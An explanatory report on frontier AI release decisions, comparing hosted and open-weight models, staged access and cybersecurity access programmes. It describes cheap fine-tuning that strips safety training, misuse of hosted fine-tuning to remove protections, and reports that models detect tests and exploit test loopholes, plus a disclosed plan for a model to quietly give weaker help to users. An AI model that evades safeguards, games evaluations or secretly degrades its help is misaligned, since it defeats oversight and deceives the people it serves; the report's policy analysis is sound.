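# Who decides how frontier AI models are released: open weights, developer control and government authority

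## What it means to release a model

Releasing an AI model means letting people outside the organisation that trained it use it. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and offer access over the internet, or publish the model's files for anyone to download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their strongest models on their own servers, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published theirs. People disagree about which course is wiser and who should choose it: the developer, the public that could run and alter a downloaded model, or a government.

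### The parts of a model

Most of the dispute concerns one component of a model, its weights. A language model converts text into numbers, puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the learned numbers in that calculation. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to the company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which would fit on a portable hard drive if stored at one byte each.

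Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can run the model and alter it. The file matters so much because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the file costs almost nothing. The training figure comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from nominees of more than thirty countries and international bodies.

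A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019 but is now obsolete. A hosted model, also called a closed model, is one that users can reach only through its provider's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data or the full training code.

Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), asks for the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. To meet that standard, a developer has to publish the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how it built the data. The extra material allows experiments that cannot be done with the finished weights alone. For example, researchers inserted new facts into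 the training data of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, and watched the model memorise or forget them as training went on.

Companies use the term "open source" more loosely. DeepSeek (2025) announced its R1 model as "fully open-source", and Meta has long described Llama the same way. Bengio and colleagues class both as open-weight, noting that Llama comes with a restrictive licence and without training code.

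Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. It takes far less computing power than the original training. OpenAI gave the harmless early example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it writes a review to match a chosen star rating. Some providers also offer fine-tuning on models they host, but they run the process and can refuse a job, whereas anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without permission.

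Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into six smaller models and published them alongside it. Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, so a competitor can try to distil a hosted model by sending it many questions, even if its weights are private. The Next Web reported that the White House had accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable.

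A developer can build safeguards, or measures against misuse, into the model by training it to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Other safeguards operate outside the model. A filter can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and the provider can monitor accounts and close those that show suspicious patterns.

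Publishing a model's weights affects external and built-in safeguards differently. Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy lacks them unless its new operator builds some. Refusal training is part of the published weights, but anyone with modest skill and the right examples can remove it by fine-tuning. Leaving harmful material out of the training data holds up better. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Hosted safeguards can be bypassed too, and according to the same assessment, the success rate of such attempts is falling but still relatively high.

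### From internal use to full open source

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems only the developer can access to systems with every component public. What outsiders can do with a system varies considerably between levels. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) also calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy because there are options in between.

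Only the developer's staff can use a fully closed model, and outsiders sometimes do not know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were both fully closed when the companies announced them. Outsiders could read the papers and look at samples the companies had picked, but they could not test the models.

A developer may next use staged access, opening the model first to selected partners, such as security researchers or trusted customers, and to more people later. The partners can look for dangerous abilities and faults while there are still few users. It matters a lot whether they use the model on the developer's servers or receive the files. Solaiman thought that restricting downloads to approved people was unreliable, since researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot watch them do it. Stability AI had already launched a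 hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, planning to publish the weights afterwards, but somebody leaked them after twelve days.

With a public hosted service, anyone who accepts the provider's terms can use the model, but only in the ways the provider supports. In a chat application, users type requests and read the answers. Through an application programming interface, or API, a customer's own software sends the requests, so a business can build a product on the model. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning. The provider can identify users, limit how much they use the model, and block them. It can also change the model without telling anyone, which makes scientific results hard to repeat and can break customers' products. Outsiders can still learn some of what providers withhold. For example, EleutherAI, a research collective, worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models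 by testing them through the API.

A user who downloads a model's weights can run it offline, keep confidential data on site, and keep using one version for as long as it is useful. The user can also fine-tune the model, including to remove its safeguards, limited only by skill and hardware. The developer does not see how the model is used or modified.

Hardware still limits who can run a released model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is what a developer makes available, from access, which is what people can use in practice. The paper calculated that the largest Llama 3.1 needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $200,000, even in a compressed format. DeepSeek's V3 needed about $256,000 of chips, not counting servers and electricity. Smaller distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. People without the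 necessary hardware can rent cloud machines or pay a company that hosts the model. Such a company receives their requests on its servers, so it can monitor them and cut them off, but they can switch to another host or buy the hardware and still use the same model.

Full open source adds the training data and code. Researchers can then trace a behaviour to its origins or repeat the training with one thing changed. EleutherAI published GPT-J and GPT-Neo this way, along with the Pile, the dataset they were trained on.

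A single scale from closed to open oversimplifies how models are released. Solaiman classes BLOOM, a multilingual model developed by more than a thousand researchers, as fully open because all its components are available. Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because its licence restricts how people may use it. Both are right, since Solaiman is measuring the availability of components and Bengio and colleagues are measuring the legal terms. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma go further and treat openness as a separate matter of degree for each component, including computing power, data, code, weights and operating records. For them, the underlying question is who controls AI, who benefits and who answers for its failures.

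### Six decisions in one word

Releasing a model involves several decisions: whether to make it available at all, when, to whom, in what form and on what terms, and whether to withdraw it later. Release authority is the power to make these decisions, and how it is distributed differs greatly between hosted and open-weight releases.

| Decision | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
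| Whether to release | Developer | Developer |
| When | Developer, who can pause or widen access in stages | Developer, until the first public upload |
| To whom | Developer, account by account | Developer for the first copy; after that, anyone who has one |
| In what form | Developer, who can change the model or its interface later | Developer chooses the files; every holder can then alter or host them |
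| On what terms | Developer, who can enforce its rules by closing accounts | Developer writes the licence, but must find violators and go to court |
| Whether to withdraw | Developer, at any time | Nobody, for copies already made |

The developer appears in almost every row, but how long it keeps control depends on how it releases the model. A hosted provider can revise each decision later, whereas a developer that publishes weights leaves most later decisions to the people who obtain them. A developer can start with a hosted service and publish the weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published.

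Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because no one can recall the copies outside the developer's reach. Bengio and colleagues note that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model from their sites, which significantly hinders casual wrongdoers, but determined ones will find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to repair. A hosted provider can fix one for everybody at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch.

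Anyone who can withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw a useful one that a hospital or a small company has come to depend on. People who favour open weights therefore tend to see the empty cell in the last row of the table as protection for users.

Leaks and theft can move a model from one column of the table to the other without the developer's agreement, so the developer's control over even the first decision depends on its security. Governments can intervene in any row by forbidding a release, setting conditions for it or ordering a withdrawal. A government can order whoever hosts a model to withdraw it, but it has to act before weights are released if it wants a say, because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them.

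Most writing on release assumes that developers have the authority to decide how their models are released. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes this point about Solaiman's levels, the recommendations of Seger and colleagues, and Shevlane's "structured access", which means offering a model through an interface that lets the developer monitor use and revoke access. All three describe choices that a developer makes about its own product. *MAIAM* proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access instead.

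### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek R1

The argument about withholding weights goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, on the ground that people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Researchers were used to sharing their models, and Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the academic reaction as largely negative. Howard also reported the charge that OpenAI had no reason to hold the model back except publicity, an early case of the suspicion that companies withhold models for their own benefit.

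In May 2019 OpenAI named its plan "staged release" and explained how it would work. It would publish larger versions of the model one at a time and look for harm after each, while sharing the largest versions with partners in AI and security. OpenAI acknowledged that the plan could only gain time, because other groups had the skill to build something similar. It based each release decision partly on how soon they were likely to do so.

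OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after first announcing it. By then, partners at Cornell University had run a survey in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". MIT Technology Review reported that the company thought both the staged release and the partnerships were worth repeating.

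The absence of misuse is weak evidence that GPT-2's staged release worked, because we would also expect it if the model had never been dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It offered GPT-3 only through an API and published no further language-model weights until August 2025. Other large companies also moved toward restricted release. Solaiman found that restricted release became more common after GPT-2, and that most language models still released near the open end of the range had fewer than six billion weights.

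Meta tried a middle course between open and closed release in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of four language models of up to 65 billion weights, which researchers could download only after Meta approved their applications. According to *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, in the trade publication Computing, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. Meta's spokesperson told CyberScoop, for *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, that the policy balanced "responsibility and openness" even though some people had tried to get round the approval process. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up with the drawbacks of both open and closed release, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it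 out."

After the leak, the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent the spread of the files, and whether it had considered an API instead. They acknowledged that open models keep a few corporations from dominating the field and help outside researchers find faults. But they complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak and seemed to have made no serious assessment of the risk beforehand, though Meta had been legally free to release the model as it did.

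Meta published later Llama models deliberately, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg publicly argued for doing so. A week later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor powerful models and build the capacity to respond, without restricting the systems then available (NTIA, 2024). It had also considered restricting the publication of weights for powerful models, and simply accepting or promoting openness.

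NTIA based its reasoning on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. It found too little evidence of such danger to justify restrictions. Because that finding reflected the evidence in 2024, the agency advised against restrictions "at this time" and wanted the government to keep the option of restricting future classes of model if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. NTIA therefore favoured open weights but assumed that the government might one day have the final say on them.

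Six months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. DeepSeek said it performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's hosted reasoning model, and Bengio and colleagues likewise describe the two as comparable on a number of benchmarks. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, and expressly permitted others to distil the model. It opened its own website and API the same day. A developer that withheld its weights could now find a rival giving away a similar model, and an American rule about publication would not have bound DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

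The dispute intensified in the summer of 2026. In June a government order shut down two Anthropic models, and in July Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and well over a hundred other organisations then signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

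## The case for leaving release decisions with developers

The main argument for hosting a model is that the developer can still change its release decision after launch, while a company that publishes the weights mostly cannot. Supporters of hosting therefore think developers should keep their strongest models on their own servers while there is serious doubt about what those models can do.

### What a host can do after launch

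Toh and Jain, in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers that a developer keeps by hosting a model and loses, copy by copy, when people download the weights. The main ones are these:

| Power | On a hosted model | Once people have copied the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The host scans requests and answers for signs of abuse | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
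| Limit | The host caps usage, or reserves some abilities for users it has checked | Each holder sets its own limits |
| Suspend accounts | The host cuts off a customer who breaks the rules | There are no accounts to close |
| Repair safeguards | The host changes a filter or retrains the model once, for everybody | Holders can ignore the new version |
| Withdraw | The host switches the model off | The copies still work |

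Companies use these powers routinely. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security specialists, from its API on 1 February 2027, and has told customers to move to a newer model before then. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens safeguards for security professionals, the company may "review, narrow, or withdraw" any permission it has granted. The shutdown of two Anthropic models on a government order in June 2026 showed that a host can withdraw even a frontier model. Customers give up some privacy under this kind of control. Anthropic requires members of the programme to let it retain their data to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations.

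Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer that publishes weights also loses the ability to trace misuse back to its source. The developer cannot ensure that text, images or video from the model are marked as AI-generated, because whoever runs the model can remove the mark.

Removing safeguards is cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. Once one group has done this, it can upload the altered model for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. The developer may have tested its own version thoroughly, but the public ends up running many versions that the developer never tested.

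Researchers have also removed the protections from a hosted model by misusing its provider's fine-tuning service. But as Toh and Jain note, the provider can detect such an attack and revoke the attacker's access.

### The irreversibility argument

The difference in what developers can do after release leads to an argument for waiting:

1. Some dangerous abilities come to light only after a model is in use.
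2. A host that learns of one can restrict, repair or withdraw the model.
3. A developer that has published the weights cannot.
4. A developer can publish a hosted model later, but cannot take back a published one.
5. So a developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous should host it and wait.

Testing before release probably misses some of what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A model can also gain unexpected abilities after release, when users fine-tune it, connect it to tools and build it into agents that act with little supervision. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do.

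The uneventful release of GPT-2 points the other way, but that model was far weaker than current ones.

Hardly anyone disputes that publication is irreversible. In the framework that the Chinese company Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional". This is a notable concession because Z.AI publishes weights itself. They infer that developers should hold open releases to a stricter standard. An ability tolerable on a monitored service may be too dangerous in a file that anybody can alter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats every step before an open release as more important because the release cannot be undone.

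The main disagreement is over whether these facts justify waiting. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open while you learn more "option value". Waiting has option value only if the developer is likely to learn something that would change its decision. Even then, waiting is justified only if that value exceeds what the public loses by going without the weights.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance (p) that a new model has a dangerous ability which testing missed. If it does, people use it to cause 100 units of harm a month (h). If the weights are public, the harm lasts for 24 months (T), until society has built defences. If the model is hosted instead, the host notices the problem and withdraws the model after one month (t).

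The expected harm from publishing is 0.05 × 100 × 24 = 120 units. The expected harm from hosting is 0.05 × 100 × 1 = 5 units. The extra harm from publishing is the difference:

p × h × (T − t) = 0.05 × 100 × (24 − 1) = 115 units

Publishing is worthwhile only if the extra benefit of openness over those two years exceeds 115 units, or about 4.8 units a month. That benefit includes everything people can do with the weights but not through the developer's service, such as private use, research and adaptation to small languages.

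The result depends heavily on quantities that nobody knows. If the chance of a hidden danger is 1 per cent instead of 5, the extra harm falls to 23 units. If the host takes a year to notice the problem, the extra harm falls to 60, because the hosted model does more damage before it is withdrawn. The calculation also assumes that nobody else publishes a model with the same ability during the two years. If someone did, withdrawal would be less useful.

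Now suppose that openness brings 10 units of benefit a month. Publishing at once yields 240 units of benefit minus 115 of extra harm, so it beats permanent hosting by 125. But the developer could instead host the model for three months and publish it if no danger appears. Since any danger would show up in the first month, this would avoid all the extra harm. The developer would have a 95 per cent chance of publishing the model and giving the public 21 months of openness, for an expected benefit of 0.95 × 10 × 21 = 199.5 units. In this example, a short wait is better than either publishing at once or hosting permanently.

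### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the irreversibility argument in a statement on 27 July 2026 but drew a milder conclusion than his critics had attributed to him. According to Axios, they had accused the company of trying to protect its business from open competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost only the computing power needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

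Amodei said that open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk than closed models" because they are hard to safeguard, monitor and withdraw. He said this of open-weight models in general, not just the most capable ones. But he wanted mandatory testing for "sufficiently capable" models of both kinds, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt weaker ones.

He also left open whether the higher risk is real. He thought testing should determine that and whether developers can reduce the risk, and he pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer. He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and his main worry was biology.

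Amodei saw no safety benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. That danger would be the same whether or not the government published the weights.

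Amodei's reliance on testing is in some tension with the irreversibility argument. If tests can miss dangerous abilities, a model that passes them may still be unsafe to publish. Someone who takes the irreversibility argument seriously would want a tested model to run on a monitored service for a while before publication.

### Objections

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) argues that the power to revoke access is much weaker than it sounds. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights. He points out that the power comes from a lab's contract with its customers, so it applies only to them, and the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". Those people can choose among two million open models on the Hugging Face platform, many of which run on a laptop. Most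 of the labs that publish weights near the frontier are also outside US jurisdiction.

Krikorian is right that no lab can revoke access to another lab's model, but some attackers probably are customers. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' own security analyses have found malicious and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. The companies could presumably see this because some of those groups were using their services. As long as one lab has an ability that none of the two million public models can match, an attacker who wants it has to get access to that lab's service or obtain its weights. The objection is therefore strongest against a lab whose hosted model is no better than what people can already download. In the worked example, if 60 per cent of the harm would move to other models after a withdrawal, the 115 units saved by hosting would shrink to 46.

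Theft of the weights would eliminate the advantage of hosting. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and they expect securing the buildings and the hardware supply chain to take years. Private companies may lack the money to protect themselves adequately, and they don't have governments' classified information about threats. A thief would get one of the strongest models and could ignore its safeguards, while honest users would still lack the weights. If we add to the example a 10 per cent chance that the weights are stolen at the start, hosting saves about 104 units instead of 115.

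People can also misuse a model hosted on the developer's servers, by getting past its filters or disguising an attack as legitimate work. The developer can act against misuse only if it notices it. If it never does, t equals T in the formula and hosting has no benefit. The case for hosting is therefore weaker for companies that monitor their services poorly.

The argument also lacks a rule for when to stop waiting. No developer can be certain that a model is free of hidden dangers, so "wait while you are unsure" could justify withholding any model forever.

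By this arithmetic, a developer should wait another month only if what it might learn is worth more than a month of openness. Suppose that after three months without incident, the chance of a hidden danger has fallen to 1 per cent, and that one more month would have a 50 per cent chance of exposing it. With 20 months left after that, waiting prevents about 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 × 20 = 10 units of expected harm and forgoes about 10 units of benefit, so this is roughly the time to publish. Real developers do not have these numbers, but they can say what they still hope to learn and how long it should take.

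*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers share more capable models openly once there is enough evidence that they are safe, and withhold or restrict them where there is a credible threat of misuse. Delaying a release would give time to gather that evidence, though somebody would still have to decide how much is enough.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a more exact answer for one common reason to wait, which is to give defenders a head start. In Commey's model, selected defenders get the AI system first and the public gets it later. The head start succeeds if the defenders have their protection in place before two things happen: capable attackers find a substitute for the system, and the developer releases it to everyone. The chance of success is

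μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the head start in years. The defenders need 1/μ years on average to put protection in place, and the attackers need 1/λ years on average to get a substitute through theft, distillation or another developer's model.

With Commey's illustrative starting values, the defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5) and the attackers a little over a year (λ = 0.95). A six-month head start then succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, a one-year head start 70 per cent and an endless one 72 per cent, so nearly all the gain comes in the first year. If the defenders instead need two years and the attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and extending it hardly helps.

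Commey also compared permanent control with other policies, accounting for casual misuse, the benefits of access and the disadvantage of irreversibility. Permanent control was the best policy mainly where casual misuse would be severe and capable attackers would be slow to find a substitute. It was best in 18 per cent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, against 31 per cent for a head start followed by publication and 44 per cent for immediate publication with safeguards. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose; with wider ranges, the share for permanent control rose to 32 per cent. The irreversibility argument can justify permanent control, but only under conditions that a developer would have to show exist.

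Some developers already offer hosted access to a model before they publish its weights. Tse and colleagues describe a staged release of GLM-5.3, in which security partners first tested the model in controlled settings and broader access, including an API, came next. The full weights followed once the safety evaluations were complete.

### Why the developer should choose

The case for letting developers decide is that their staff are the first to see what a new model can do, and they can hold it back without waiting for anyone else to agree. Most of the argument so far is about where a model should run. That does not show that the company running it should make the decisions, because a government or an independent body could give the company orders.

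In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after safety testing showed that it had reached critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By late November, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra among the models available with standard safeguards to customers without special clearance. OpenAI itself discovered the abilities, decided to delay the model and later decided to end the delay.

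Developers have also used their control to decide which outsiders get powerful hacking tools first. Anthropic and OpenAI both run staged-access programmes for cybersecurity, where the same ability can help someone repair software or break into it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to share Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

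Anthropic chose who could use the model. Its launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic said it limited access because similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and defenders should repair important software first.

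On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA received access.

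By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. But attackers could still exploit these flaws until someone fixed them, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. In Commey's formula, if attackers need nine months on average to find a substitute for Anthropic's model and defenders need nine months to install their patches, the defenders finish first only half the time, however long Anthropic restricts the model.

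The selection also left out most of the people who might need the model. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It made general release conditional on safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow defensive work. At that point it knew of no developer that had built such safeguards.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

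OpenAI made broader access a principle of Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme it started in February 2026. In April it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on clear criteria and identity checks, and to automate the process over time. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reported that the company also argued against restricting such systems to a limited group of approved partners.

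OpenAI nevertheless kept its most permissive models for a smaller group. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) said the company expected to widen access as it got better at verifying users and monitoring misuse. The company launched Daybreak, its broader set of cybersecurity products, the same month. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI imposed the controls because the abilities that help a defender find and fix a weakness could also help an attacker.

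In August OpenAI divided Daybreak access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders its general models without some of the usual filters, which had been blocking legitimate work. Daybreak Red added specialised models for tasks such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in an internal test the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the general model with Blue access completed 2 per cent. OpenAI said it wanted to equip trusted defenders before attackers could use AI at scale. It controlled access through identity checks, monitoring, legal declarations and limits on approved uses.

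The Daybreak partners that joined in August included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

Whatever its view of central decisions in principle, OpenAI makes quite a few of them about access to Daybreak. Anyone can apply, but OpenAI reviews each request and does not promise access, even to paying customers. Besides identity and risk, it considers whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is hard to measure objectively. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and organisations with Red access need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

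The two programmes have become more alike. Glasswing began with partners that Anthropic had picked, but since October the company has taken applications for three tiers of access, the lowest of which is open to individuals. Anthropic considers what an applicant does, whom it serves and whether a government could force it to hand over access. It places Glasswing members in the highest tier and now reviews new applicants for that tier with the US government.

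## The case for publishing the weights

Under Glasswing and Daybreak, two companies decide who may use some of the world's most capable AI tools. Supporters of open weights object to this even when the companies choose well. They think it is dangerous for a few firms to control such an important technology. They also argue that outsiders can better find and correct faults in a model when they have its weights, that open weights free users from a provider's prices, rules and shutdowns, and that competition among many suppliers spreads the benefits of AI.

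### The letter of July 2026

All four arguments appear in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter Microsoft published on 24 July 2026. The release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, and Axios reported that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

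The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of what they publish and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose prohibition, partly because defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. They add that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, sometimes without outsiders noticing. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which fits poorly with their concession, because nobody can withdraw a published model by the time it has demonstrably caused harm.

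The signatories warn policymakers not to confuse distillation, a common way of improving and testing models, with misappropriation. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them. But they do not explain which efforts are unlawful, as the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan pointed out in Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether they would count distilling a hosted model in breach of the provider's terms as unlawful.

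The letter had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Mozilla. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined the same day, put the number at 32, by which time OpenAI had signed. Google had joined by the end of the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) gave the count as 77 on 28 July, and *Open letters about AI development* (2026), by the software developer Willison, gave it as 235 on 2 August. Microsoft counted more than 270 on 3 August.

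The long list of signatories shows broad support, though open weights would help many of them sell chips, cloud services or software. They ask the government to leave developers free to publish, but the letter does not commit them to publish anything themselves. OpenAI and Google signed while keeping their best models on their own servers.

### The danger of concentrated control

Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, goes further than the letter. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he disputes the usual conclusion that a few responsible companies should control access.

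Konwinski starts from the idea that AI is becoming a basic resource, like railways, electricity or the internet, on which everyone else will have to build. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, so only a few companies can do it. Those companies then decide who works at the frontier, what those people may research and how much everyone else gets to see. He thinks many of the people running these companies are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system."

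There is good evidence that frontier development is concentrated. Companies now produce more than 90 per cent of notable frontier models, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited by the consultancy BCG. The leading companies have also become more secretive. Bratton reports in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* that Stanford found OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details of their training software.

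Relying on a few AI providers is dangerous partly because one mistake can affect many organisations at once. If most banks and hospitals depend on three hosted models, a breach, an outage or a bad decision at one provider disrupts a large share of them. Open weights reduce that danger by letting each organisation run its own copy, but they do not remove it, because all copies of a popular model share its flaws.

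### Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5

Konwinski's main example is a policy that Anthropic announced and abandoned within two days. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use. Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, that Fable would secretly give weaker help with building frontier language models. This included work such as designing AI chips, linking many machines to train one model, and building the software for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

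Anthropic restricted other subjects openly. If someone asked Fable about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, or seemed to be trying to distil it, a less powerful model answered and the user saw a notice. But the limits on AI development would "not be visible to the user", according to Anthropic's original text. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted that text before Anthropic replaced it.

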